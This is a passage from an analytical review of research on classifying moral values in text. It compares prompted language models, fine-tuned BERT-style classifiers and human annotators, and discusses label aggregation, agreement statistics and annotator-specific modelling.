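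The two rankings are compatible, because a prompted model could be worse than a fine-tuned one and still better than the average annotator. *The Moral Gap* gives no scores for people, and *Beyond Human Judgment* tested no fine-tuned model. The studies' conflicting rates of missed cases are harder to explain. On Reddit comments about loyalty, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 54% of cases in one study and 9% in the other. Much of that difference comes from what each study counted as a case.

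### Inclusive labels

*The Moral Gap* used inclusive labels, so a text counted as expressing loyalty, for example, if at least one annotator marked it that way. Skórski and Landowska fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a newer relative of BERT from Microsoft, on four fifths of each corpus and tested it on the rest. They also tested how well it transferred from one corpus to the other. The prompted models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, each with a simple prompt and a more elaborate one.

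The table gives F1 scores. The "best prompted" columns show the highest score that any of the five models reached with either prompt, which slightly favours the prompted models.

| | Reddit: DeBERTa | Reddit: DeBERTa trained on tweets | Reddit: best prompted | Twitter: DeBERTa | Twitter: DeBERTa trained on Reddit | Twitter: best prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
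| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Loyalty | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Authority | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Sanctity | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

DeBERTa leads the best prompted model by 0.08 to 0.19 when it has trained on the corpus it is tested on, but is roughly level with it when it has trained only on the other corpus. Most of DeBERTa's advantage seems to come from learning how a particular group of annotators labels a particular kind of text, which a prompted model has no chance to learn.

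The false negative rates in *The Moral Gap* need more careful reading than the F1 scores. A false negative rate should equal one minus recall, and for the prompted models it does. For DeBERTa, the two match on only three of the ten combinations of corpus and foundation. On Reddit comments about care, its listed recall is 0.72, which implies a false negative rate of 28%, but the listed rate is 15.6%. DeBERTa's listed false negative rates must come from a lower threshold for flagging than its precision and recall do. Comparing its 15.6% with Claude Sonnet 4's 31.6% therefore exaggerates the difference, because DeBERTa misses 28% of cases at the threshold used for its F1 score.

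This problem does not change the F1 ranking. DeBERTa's F1 on Reddit, recalculated from the listed error rates, ranges from 0.38 for sanctity to 0.69 for care, and DeBERTa still beats the best prompted model on every foundation. If the researchers used the test texts to choose the thresholds, the published F1 scores are also slightly too high.

A stricter threshold explains some of the prompted models' misses. The elaborate prompt encouraged models to mark more values, and with it Claude Sonnet 3.7 found 56% of the loyalty cases on Twitter instead of 29%. Its F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.51. On Reddit, it found 74% instead of 42%, but its false positive rate rose from 9% to 35% and its F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.32. Loyalty labels are much rarer there, so extra flags are more often wrong. (In the Reddit results for this prompt, the figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini are identical in every row,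 which must be a copying error.)

Skórski and Landowska show that prompted models are worse than DeBERTa at predicting whether any of a few annotators applied a label, and that even DeBERTa loses much of this ability when tested on a different corpus. Their conclusion that prompted models have fundamental limitations in moral reasoning is too strong for these results.

### People miss inclusive labels too

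*The Moral Gap* has no human baseline, but a rough one is easy to calculate for Twitter. At least one annotator marked care on 40.6% of the tweets, and the inclusive rule labels all of these as care. The average annotator marked care on only about 20% of the tweets, or about half of those the rule labels as care.

| Twitter, inclusive labels | Missed by the average annotator | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4 | F1 of the average annotator | F1 of Claude Sonnet 4 | F1 of DeBERTa |
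|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 51% | 25% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Fairness | 47% | 32% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Loyalty | 56% | 68% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Authority | 57% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Sanctity | 60% | 65% | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Under the inclusive rule, the average annotator misses about as many authority cases as Claude does with the simple prompt, and twice as many care cases. A high false negative rate under this rule is therefore not unique to prompted models.

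The inclusive rule inflates the annotators' F1 scores, because any label an annotator assigns counts as correct. DeBERTa still scores 0.09 to 0.14 higher. It was trained on thousands of labels from the whole group, so its predictions can match the labels assigned by at least one annotator more closely than a single annotator's own labels do.

### How the Dawid–Skene method infers a label

*Beyond Human Judgment* used neither the inclusive nor the majority rule. Skorski and Landowska used a variant of the Dawid–Skene method, which assumes that every text has one true label that nobody observes, and that each annotator reports it with their own error rates. The probability that text *i* truly has label *k* is

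Pr(*z*ᵢ = *k*) ∝ π*ₖ* × ∏*ⱼ* θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *y*ᵢ*ⱼ*)

π*ₖ* is how common label *k* is, *y*ᵢ*ⱼ* is the label that annotator *j* gave the text, and θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *y*ᵢ*ⱼ*) is the probability that this annotator gives that label when the true label is *k*. The product runs over everyone who labelled the text.

None of these quantities is known, so the method estimates the label frequencies and error rates that best explain all the labels in the corpus. An annotator who often disagrees with otherwise consistent colleagues gets high estimated error rates, so their labels count for less. Skorski and Landowska also used a weak prior assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong, equivalent to an expected accuracy of 80% for a yes-or-no label.

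The invented post about soldiers sleeping on the street, which one of its four annotators marked for fairness, shows how the rules differ. Suppose that each value is present in 20% of posts, and that every annotator finds half of the real cases and wrongly marks 10% of the others. For fairness, the calculation is:

- Present: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125
- Absent: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0583

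The probability that the post expresses fairness is 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0583), or 0.18. So the post counts as expressing fairness under the inclusive rule, but not under the majority rule or the Dawid–Skene method.

The last two columns of the next table include a prompted model as a fifth annotator. The model misses 20% of real cases and wrongly marks 16% of the others.

| | Marked by | Inclusive | More than half | Probability, people only | Probability if the model marks it | Probability if the model doesn't |
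|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3 of 4 | yes | yes | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Loyalty | 2 of 4 | yes | no | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Fairness | 1 of 4 | yes | no | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Authority | 0 of 4 | no | no | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

For loyalty and fairness, the model's answer decides which label is more probable. The model would then be right about both, whatever it answered.

Skorski and Landowska did add each model as an annotator before estimating the true labels. The size of the effect in their data is uncertain because their method estimates error rates together with the labels, whereas the example uses fixed rates close to the averages they report. People get the same kind of advantage, since their own labels also help determine the estimated labels. But the advantage is larger when few others have labelled a text, and most of the news passages have only one human label.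 A cleaner test would infer the labels from people alone and, when scoring a person, exclude that person's own labels.

### Ranking prompted models among annotators

Skorski and Landowska ranked the models by balanced accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were at or above the 75th percentile of annotators in 38 of the 45 combinations of model, corpus and foundation. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the cases that the inferred labels marked as positive, while people missed 52.7%. The models had more false positives, with 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people.

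The Reddit percentiles look much more precise than they are. Only six annotators and one model were ranked, so each place is worth about 14 percentile points, and a model at the 86th percentile was second out of seven. Adding or removing one careful annotator could have changed the result considerably.

The models did much worse at judging whether a text had any moral content. On Twitter they ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentiles. On Reddit, Claude was at the 57th percentile and the other two were at the 14th, which is last place. All three models' balanced accuracy on Reddit was below the human average of 75%. They may have done poorly because a model that flags each of five values slightly too often will flag far too many texts for at least one value.

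Balanced accuracy also gives little weight to each false positive when a value is rare. For loyalty on Reddit, Llama 4 Maverick missed 9.7% of cases and wrongly flagged 24.8% of the other comments. Human annotators missed 52.4% and wrongly flagged 5.4% on average. Llama's balanced accuracy is therefore 83%, compared with 71% for people. But if 10% of comments express loyalty, Llama's F1 would be 0.44, and an annotator with the average human error rates would have an F1 of 0.49. Which of them ranks higher depends on whether missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm.

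Skorski and Landowska also ran GPT-5 mini, a newer model, on the news passages, and it didn't do better. It ranked between the 45th and 49th percentiles on loyalty, authority and sanctity, at the 76th on fairness and at the 81st on care. GPT-5 mini is a small model, so these results are little evidence about the leading models of its time, but they show that a model added as an extra annotator won't necessarily rank high.

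To check whether people miss so much, Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert to review posts in which a model had marked many more values than the annotators. The expert sided with the model in most cases. But they selected only posts where the model had marked more, so the review can't show how often the model missed values that people had noticed.

Some of the published examples are also debatable. No annotator found moral content in a comment urging someone to call the police about a stolen cat, but Claude marked care, fairness and authority. Care and fairness seem reasonable. Claude marked authority because the comment appeals to the police, but that appeal is arguably just practical advice. It also marked sanctity in a comment about a therapist because it read the comment as treating confidentiality as sacred. The Twitter coding guide told annotators to avoid this kind of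 speculation.

A deeper problem is that the method assumes there is one true label. That is reasonable when annotators disagree because one of them made a mistake, but when they have different ideas of what counts as loyalty, the method still treats their disagreement as somebody's error. In that case, the 52.7% figure partly measures how far people's concepts differ from the one the method infers.

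The two studies also got different answers from Claude Sonnet 4. In *The Moral Gap*, it flagged about 14% of the Reddit comments for loyalty with the simple prompt. The error rates in *Beyond Human Judgment* imply that it flagged at least 19.5%, because the overall share flagged can't be lower than the false positive rate when recall is higher than that rate. So the share of loyalty cases it missed fell from 54% to 9% partly because it flagged loyalty more often, perhaps because of a different prompt. The new labels must account for much of the rest of the drop.

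### Majority labels without the ambiguous texts

In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) also found that a prompted model could outperform the average annotator when scored against majority labels on the Reddit corpus. They counted a value as present if at least half of the annotators marked it.

The study first removed many of the difficult texts. It left out the comments on French politics because annotators agreed too little on them, and it dropped comments with a single annotator, labels from annotators who were unsure, and comments labelled both moral and nonmoral. This left 5,594 of the 10,717 comments on everyday life and US politics. Individual annotators still differed from the rest on whether a comment was moral in 12% of cases. Skórski and Landowska criticise the study for this filtering, and they are right that its scores can't represent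 the full corpus.

But the comparison between people and models is fairer than in many studies. Bulla and colleagues removed one annotator at a time, built the reference label from the others, and scored both the removed annotator and the models against it. They did this for the comments on everyday life, which had six annotators, and used only comments that at least three of them had labelled. If only two other annotators had labelled a comment, a mark from one of them was enough under the majority rule, which required half of the votes. The majority rule therefore worked like the inclusive rule on those comments.

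| F1, weighted by number of labels | Average annotator | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fairness | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Purity | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| All five | 0.59 | 0.66 |

GPT-4 got these scores with a two-step prompt, first classifying whether the comment was moral and then identifying which values it expressed. GPT-3.5 reached 0.63 overall with a single prompt. The open models scored lower than people, with Llama 3 70B the closest at 0.57. If every annotator counts equally, GPT-4's lead over people shrinks from 0.07 to 0.03.

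Bulla and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be closer to the average human judgement than a typical person is. Any model gets this advantage by predicting the popular answer.

The best individual annotators still scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on the same comments, 0.71 to 0.69. The much larger gap on authority, 0.67 to 0.23, is probably based on only four positive comments, since every recall score in that comparison is a multiple of one quarter.

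A prompted model can also seem to overdetect loyalty when scored against majority labels and underdetect it when scored against inclusive ones. With majority labels on the filtered comments from both topics, GPT-4 found 69% of the loyalty cases, but only 26% of its flags were correct. With inclusive labels on Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4 found 47% of the loyalty cases, and 35% of its flags were correct. The models and prompts differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is in the expected direction. A stricter rule removes positive labels, mostly from texts with weak evidence, so the same flags gain recall and lose precision.

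### Prompting and fine-tuning the same model

Comparisons between DeBERTa and Claude mix up the effect of fine-tuning with differences between the models. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by fine-tuning ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on the same data as a small BERT model and testing both on 2,983 social media posts.

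| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, instructions only | 0.22 |
| Word counts from a psychological dictionary | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT, with a few examples | 0.32 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT, fine-tuned | 0.53 |

Fine-tuning raised ChatGPT's F1 by 0.31, while replacing BERT with a fine-tuned ChatGPT added only 0.05. Training on the annotators' labels mattered much more than the choice of model. Consistent with this, DeBERTa lost most of its lead when it had not been trained on the same corpus.

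Without examples in the prompt, ChatGPT's main problem was false positives. Its odds of calling a post moral were about 13 times those of the human raters. With a few examples, it overcorrected, and its odds of calling a post nonmoral were nearly twice theirs. The fine-tuned BERT came closest to the human distribution of labels, even though the fine-tuned ChatGPT had a higher F1. BERT might therefore be the better choice for studying how common each value is in a community.

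The identity of the annotators also affected the results. When prompted without examples, ChatGPT was slightly less likely to agree with conservative annotators, and its odds of agreeing with collectivist ones were 30% lower. If a reference label comes from only three or four people, a model's score depends partly on who those people are.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of how well current prompted models perform. *Less Is Moral* (2026) uses a similar design with a newer model. Its baselines include Mformer, MoralBERT, GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on 30,000 examples from Mformer's training data, and MoVa, which prompts GPT-4o mini without fine-tuning it. For F1, the study tunes a separate decision threshold for each label on shared validation data. This addresses the threshold problem for models that output a probability, but a prompted model that only answers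 yes or no has no threshold to tune. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so the study doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 would compare with fine-tuned ones.

### The same statistic for every pair

The simplest way to avoid choosing a reference label is to compare raters in pairs, each person with every other person and each model with every person.

*EMONA* (Lei, Miah and colleagues, 2024) did this for events in news articles. Its annotators decided whether the writer or a quoted person expressed a moral judgement of an event, and if so, which of the ten virtues and vices it involved. All five annotators labelled the same 25 articles, with 3,194 events in total. The figures are Cohen's kappas.

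| | Is there a moral judgement? | Which virtue or vice? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, average | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Two people, lowest pair | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 and a person, average | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 and a person, average | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B and a person, average | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| One person and the majority, average | 0.70 | 0.87 |

GPT-4 scored slightly below the least consistent pair of people on whether there was a moral judgement, and clearly below them on which value it involved. In the last row, Lei and colleagues compare each person with a majority that includes that person's own vote, which raises people's score on whether there was a moral judgement by 0.17, to 0.70. Comparing GPT-4's 0.47 with that figure would make its gap to people look about four times as large as it does in the pairwise comparison.

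Lei and colleagues also fine-tuned Longformer, but they report its F1 and not its kappa. Across all 400 articles, it reached an F1 of 0.64 for detecting moral judgements, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4. Its precision and recall, and the 21% of events that carry a moral label, imply a kappa of about 0.53, the same as the average between two people. The same calculation gives 0.49 for GPT-4, close to its measured 0.47, so the estimate for Longformer is probably close too. Comparing that estimate with agreement between two people is reasonably fair, because 375 of the 400 articles had only one annotator, so Longformer was scored mostly against individuals. On choosing among the ten values and "nonmoral", Longformer had a macro F1 of 0.40 and GPT-4 had 0.31.

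*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) used pairwise agreement on a different task, deciding whether a German text "moralises", or uses a moral value to support a demand. "We should stop eating meat because animals suffer" would count, but a neutral report about child poverty would not. Five people and five models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, labelled 150 texts. Each model was tested with seven prompts. The people received the same detailed instructions as the models.

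In this study, people agreed with each other more than they agreed with the models. All five people agreed on 61% of the texts, and four of the five agreed on another 19%. This implies that two people agreed on about 80% of the texts on average, a PABAK of 0.60. The models labelled 59% of the texts as moralising, while people labelled about 32% on average. Even if the models had labelled every text that people did as moralising, a model and a person could agree on at most 73% of the texts on average, a PABAK of 0.46.

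The three experts, who had worked on the project for more than a year, marked 38% of the texts on average, while the two student assistants marked 23% to 24%. The experts also agreed with each other more than any other group did. This must be partly because they had developed the definition together, so their agreement is a demanding standard for a model given only the instructions.

Becker and colleagues also report that the students' labels matched the models' labels more closely than the experts' labels did. This is surprising because the students marked the fewest texts as moralising and the models marked the most. Given that gap, the students could have matched the models on at most about 65% of texts, so the experts must have matched them even less often. The models and the experts apparently disagreed about which texts moralise as well as how many do.

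The prompt strongly affected some models' scores. On the full test set, Claude 3.5 Haiku's macro F1 rose from 0.36 with minimal instructions to 0.70 with a detailed definition and a request to explain its reasoning. Becker and colleagues did not fine-tune a model, so their study can't show whether training on the experts' labels would have closed the remaining gap.

The 2026 study of ETHICS items by Machidon and colleagues covers newer prompted models, but it compares people with each other in pairs and models with the human majority. The strongest open model matched that majority on 85.9% of items, slightly less often than the leading models did. Each item has three annotators, so it would be easy to calculate each model's agreement with each person from the same labels.

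## Predicting individual annotators instead of the majority

Most of the classifiers discussed so far give one answer per text, so when annotators disagree, that answer must differ from at least one annotator's. Some researchers instead train a model to predict each annotator's label. If the model predicts labels better when given the annotator's identity, part of the disagreement is systematic.

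### Systematic disagreement and noise

Agreement statistics can't distinguish consistent differences between annotators from inconsistency within each annotator. If 70% of labels condemn an action, two annotators agree equally often whether the same 70% of people always condemn it or every person condemns it 70% of the time. Knowing each annotator's past labels helps a model predict their judgements only in the first case.

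Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that majority labels can create noise. Two posts containing the same phrase may go to different panels. If most of one panel finds the phrase offensive and most of the other doesn't, the posts get opposite labels, even if every annotator is consistent.

*Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) takes the opposite approach and removes noise from the annotations before training. Yet one of its examples, a tweet from the Baltimore protests that asks "who r the thugs now", looks more like a difference of opinion than noise, because the right label depends on whether the annotator supports the police.

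Some disagreement is predictable from the text alone. Álvarez and Araque (2024), in *Moral Disagreement over Serious Matters*, fine-tuned BERT to predict which tweets in the Twitter corpus would divide annotators. F1 was 0.79 on the Baltimore tweets and 0.71 on the election tweets, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. On the hate-speech tweets, it was only 0.48. Words like "god", "duty" and "racist" pointed to disagreement, while "photo" and "traffic" pointed to agreement. The datasets were small, with 193 to 845 tweets per topic.

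### How an annotator layer works

Ren and colleagues added an "annotator layer" to BERT and trained it on the individual labels of all 23 annotators in the Twitter corpus. They used a separate model for each moral foundation, and each model labels a tweet as virtue, vice or absent.

The simpler version gives each annotator *j* three numbers, one per class, and adds them to the scores that BERT's vector *h* produces:

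scores = *Wh* + *b* + *B*ⱼ

Suppose the shared part of the care model scores a tweet 1.0 for virtue, −0.5 for vice and 1.5 for absent. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.35, 0.08 and 0.57, so the prediction is "absent". If an annotator has a bias of +0.6 for virtue and −0.6 for absent, the probability of virtue rises to 0.62 and the prediction becomes "virtue". During training, a penalty keeps the average bias across annotators close to zero, so the shared part describes a typical annotator.

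An annotator's three numbers are the same for every tweet. They can describe someone who ticks care readily, but not someone who ticks it for injured police officers and not for injured protesters. The stronger version can do both. It compresses BERT's vector into 256 numbers, *z*, and gives each annotator their own weight matrix and offset:

scores = *W*ⱼ*z* + *b*ⱼ

This takes 771 numbers per annotator instead of three.

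Both versions resemble earlier designs. Davani and colleagues also gave each annotator a separate classification layer on top of a shared BERT. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, learned a vector *f*ⱼ for each annotator and added it to the text's vector *h* before a shared classification layer. If that layer is linear, its output is *W*(*h* + *f*ⱼ) + *b* = *Wh* + *b* + *Wf*ⱼ, so the annotator's vector shifts each class score by the same amount for every text, as in the simpler version by Ren and colleagues.

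Mokhberian and colleagues tested offensiveness, irony and toxicity, and Davani and colleagues tested hate speech and emotions. Neither of these earlier studies used moral labels, so the results on the Twitter corpus are useful evidence of how well such designs work on moral values.

### Where knowing the annotator helps most

These are the macro F1 scores on individual labels:

| | BERT | With biases | With linear maps | Total gain |
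|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.573 | 0.646 | 0.713 | 0.140 |
| Care | 0.674 | 0.702 | 0.751 | 0.077 |
| Fairness | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.749 | 0.052 |
| Loyalty | 0.621 | 0.643 | 0.700 | 0.079 |
| Purity | 0.563 | 0.627 | 0.729 | 0.166 |
| Average | 0.626 | 0.666 | 0.728 | 0.102 |

(Ren and colleagues give the average with biases as 0.668, but their five scores average 0.666.)

The gains are large, and three numbers per annotator are enough to achieve about two fifths of the average gain. Most of the improvement is on the moral classes, since standard BERT already has an F1 above 0.90 on "absent". The F1 for the virtue of purity rises from 0.335 to 0.600. The F1 for degradation, the corresponding vice, rises from 0.398 to 0.619, a gain of 0.221, though the paper's summary of improvements lists it as 0.121.

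Ren and colleagues report low to moderate Krippendorff's alphas, with noticeably lower values for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. They conclude that annotator layers help more on foundations with more disagreement. Authority and purity fit this conclusion well. They had the lowest initial scores and so the most room to improve, but the linear maps also closed 33% and 38% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 17% to 24% for the other foundations. Loyalty doesn't fit, because it gained hardly more than care.

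Part of the gain on authority may come from the roughly 1,600 hate-speech tweets that only one of three annotators marked for that foundation. If the same person made most of those marks, a model given the annotator's identity could predict nearly all of the labels on these tweets correctly. That pattern would be real, but it would reflect one student's reading of the guidelines more than the ambiguity of authority in general.

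### The cost for combined labels

Many users need one label per tweet, so Ren and colleagues ran all 23 annotator layers on each tweet, averaged the predicted probabilities and picked the most likely class. The version with biases did about as well as a standard BERT trained on aggregated labels, but the version with linear maps did substantially worse, especially on the foundations where it had improved most at predicting individual labels.

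This is probably because most annotators read tweets on only some of the topics. The corpus has about 5,600 labels per annotator for each foundation, but they are spread very unevenly, and some groups of annotators have no tweets in common. When all 23 layers are active, a layer trained on one topic also scores tweets on topics its annotator never saw, and training doesn't constrain how its 771 numbers affect those scores. Biases are safer because they change every tweet's scores by the same amount and nearly cancel out when averaged.

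Results on hate speech support this explanation. Davani and colleagues also combined the predictions for all their annotators, and the F1 against the majority label rose from 0.573 to 0.595. Their 18 annotators had read an average of about 17% of the posts, close to the 16% in the Twitter corpus. But all the posts came from one social network, so each layer had probably been trained on the kinds of post it was tested on.

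The test was also somewhat unfair to the linear maps, because it compared an average over 23 predicted annotators, which estimates what the whole group would say, with a label aggregated from only the three or four people who read the tweet. Averaging only those people's layers would be a fairer test of whether the model had learned their views, although it wouldn't help with tweets that nobody has labelled.

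Ren and colleagues conclude more broadly that a high score on aggregated labels can hide large differences between annotators. That is true, but it doesn't make the aggregated score wrong. A researcher who wants to know how common appeals to loyalty are in a million tweets may reasonably prefer the model that best predicts the aggregated label.

### Moral outlook or labelling habit?

An annotator's labels can be predictable without reflecting their moral values. For example, someone might tick "authority" whenever a tweet names a politician, regardless of how much they value authority.

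Ren and colleagues tested one such reason. For each annotator and label, they divided the rate at which the annotator used the label by the rate across all annotators. Someone who marks a virtue on 20% of tweets when the overall rate is 10% gets a ratio of 2. The model performed about as well with these ratios as with the learned biases.

They still argue that the biases capture more than label frequencies, because the two are far apart, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.446. But this doesn't show that the difference improves predictions. The simplest reading is that the biases mostly capture how often each person uses each label.

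Those frequencies also depend on what people read. Most Hurricane Sandy tweets are moral, so an annotator who labelled many of them will apply more moral labels than an equally strict colleague who labelled hate speech. To reduce this problem, Ren and colleagues looked at four annotators who had read similar tweets. Two of them leaned towards "absent" on both care and fairness, which looks like general caution. The other two both leaned towards harm on the care foundation but had opposite biases on fairness. Different readings of the guidelines could explain that pattern, but general caution can't.

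The linear maps raise average macro F1 by a further 0.062, so they must learn something about how annotators respond to particular tweets. Moral outlook is most likely to matter here, but the maps could also learn that an annotator ticked more boxes on one topic than on another, perhaps because the annotator labelled that topic early in their training.

*Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts*, a late 2025 conference abstract with the same lead author, Ren, presents similar layers as measures of annotators' reliability and bias. One of them estimates how accurately each person reports a "hidden ground truth". The 2026 paper instead treats the differences between annotators as individual perspectives. The labels alone can't show which description is right, because a consistent error and a consistent opinion produce the same data.

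Information about the annotators could help predict their labels. Hoover and colleagues collected their demographics, political ideology and answers to a moral foundations questionnaire, but Ren and colleagues didn't have access to these. One could test whether annotators who care more about purity also mark it more often. With 23 annotators, though, a correlation would have to be above about 0.41 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

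*That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge "cancelling", collected annotators' moral profiles along with their labels. Annotators agreed more on the stance of a text (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.501) than on its acceptability (0.222). The study sorted them into clusters that differed most in how much they valued purity and authority. With such data, researchers can check whether a person's values predict their labels, instead of inferring the values from the labels.

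### Separate models for each annotator

Álvarez and Araque fine-tuned a separate BERT on each annotator's labels, one topic at a time. Macro F1 varied widely, ranging from 0.13 to 0.79 on the All Lives Matter tweets.

They attribute the largest gaps mainly to how much each person labelled. This explains the 0.13, which belongs to an annotator with only 94 tweets, but not the results for the person listed as annotator 02:

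| | Tweets read by annotator 02 | F1 for annotator 02 | Lowest F1 among others with at least 1,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 3,452 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Black Lives Matter | 3,690 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Election | 4,088 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

A model trained on thousands of this annotator's own labels still predicted those labels badly. The annotator may have been inconsistent, or may have used some labels so rarely that macro F1 was low. In either case, knowing who labelled a tweet doesn't make every annotator predictable.

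Álvarez and Araque then added the separate models' predictions to the text of each tweet and trained another BERT to predict the aggregated label. F1 rose on all six topics they used, from 0.61 to 0.88 on the election tweets and from 0.16 to 0.66 on hate speech.

The hate-speech result is hard to believe. The separate models for that topic had F1 scores of about 0.15, roughly what a program would get by labelling every tweet nonmoral if 90% of the tweets were nonmoral. If the models did that, their predictions could not help raise F1 to 0.66. The combined model probably received predictions for tweets on which the separate models had been trained, or even the annotators' labels. These gains are therefore weak evidence that combining perspectives improves a classifier on new tweets.

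A revised version of *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) reports that adapting models to individual annotators brought only modest gains on Reddit comments, mostly for people whose labels often differed from the majority's.

### Annotators the model has never seen

Ren and colleagues suggest that the types of annotator they found might categorise people in general. But they tested their model only on new tweets labelled by annotators who were also in the training data, and it has no layer for a new annotator.

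Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation*, tested how many labels a model needs from a new annotator to predict that person's other labels. They had 24 trained undergraduates label the same 2,000 Reddit posts as moral or not. Agreement between them was 0.26 (Fleiss' kappa). Because they all labelled the same posts, their disagreements can't come from having read different ones.

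The method first trains a RoBERTa model on all the training labels of a few annotators, with one classification layer per annotator, as in the design of Davani and colleagues. It then adapts the model to each remaining annotator using a small number of their labels. In the table, six annotators provided the full set of labels, and the model was adapted to the other 18. The first and last rows are estimates from the published agreement and label frequencies.

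| | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| A program that calls every post moral | At most 0.78 |
| One layer per annotator, all labels from all 24 | 0.776 |
| Two stages, 16 random posts per newcomer | 0.795 |
| Two stages, 128 random posts per newcomer | 0.798 |
| One annotator scored against another | About 0.73 |

Golazizian and colleagues emphasise that their method beats the full model with 25% of the labels. That figure excludes the labels from new annotators. Including them, at 128 posts each, raises it to about 30%, which is still a large saving.

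The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because the annotators called 64% of the posts moral on average, and a model that called every post moral would score up to 0.78. The full model may therefore have learned very little, and the two-stage method is only slightly better. Increasing the labels per newcomer from 16 to 128 raised F1 by only 0.003, so there is little sign that the model learned much about each person's views. On the rarer care label, the best result with six full annotators was 0.483, compared with 0.469 for the full model.

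F1 also varied widely between annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.130 for the full model. Choosing an equal number of moral and nonmoral posts for each newcomer reduced it to 0.117, but this requires knowing the newcomer's labels in advance. With randomly chosen posts, it was 0.134.

If demographics predicted labels, a model might be able to predict a new person's labels without having seen any of them. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 annotators in the United States. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, to predict individual ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

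For annotators in the training data, demographics improved predictions a little and the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. For new annotators, neither noticeably improved predictions over using the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found out why demographics had helped with familiar annotators. The gains came mainly from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, so the description identified them individually. Predictions did not consistently improve for annotators who shared a profile with many others.

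None of the five tasks used moral labels, and demographics could matter more for those. Age and education are only rough indicators of moral outlook, so political views or questionnaire answers might still help predict how new annotators would label. But the result is a good reason to doubt that types learned from 23 students would describe the public.

Grouping annotators is a possible compromise between predicting the majority label and modelling each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and models each cluster. On its subjective tasks, this worked better than using majority labels or modelling each annotator separately. A cluster also has more training labels than one person, which would help with annotators who labelled only a few tweets.

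### How to score predictions of individuals

A model that predicts individual annotators has to be scored against each annotator's own labels. There are two common ways to do this. Global F1 pools all pairs of texts and annotators, so people who labelled more texts count for more. Annotator-level F1 is calculated for each person and then averaged, so everyone counts equally.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Mokhberian and colleagues compared three models on tweets labelled for offensiveness by 819 people, who contributed about 60 labels each on average:

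| | Global F1 | Annotator-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer for everybody | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| Separate layer per annotator | 0.742 | 0.619 |
| Vector per annotator, shared layer | 0.774 | 0.697 |

Models with a separate layer for each annotator score higher on global F1 than models that predict a single answer, but lower on annotator-level F1, because the layers for annotators with few labels are poorly trained. The macro F1 scores on the Twitter corpus pool all annotators, and a few of them supplied much of the data, so the gains for the rest could be smaller.

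Another approach is to compare the distribution of predicted labels with the distribution of real ones. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a report on a series of competitions for models that learn from disagreement, describes an earlier edition that used cross-entropy for this comparison, alongside F1. Orlikowski and colleagues used Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to produce the other. If half the annotators rate a text 2 and half rate it 4, and a model predicts 3 for everyone, the distance is 1. For a yes-or-no label, the distance is the difference between the two shares of "yes".

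Identification numbers reduced this distance most on texts that people disagreed about, so the models had learned something about who disagrees as well as how each person usually rates texts.

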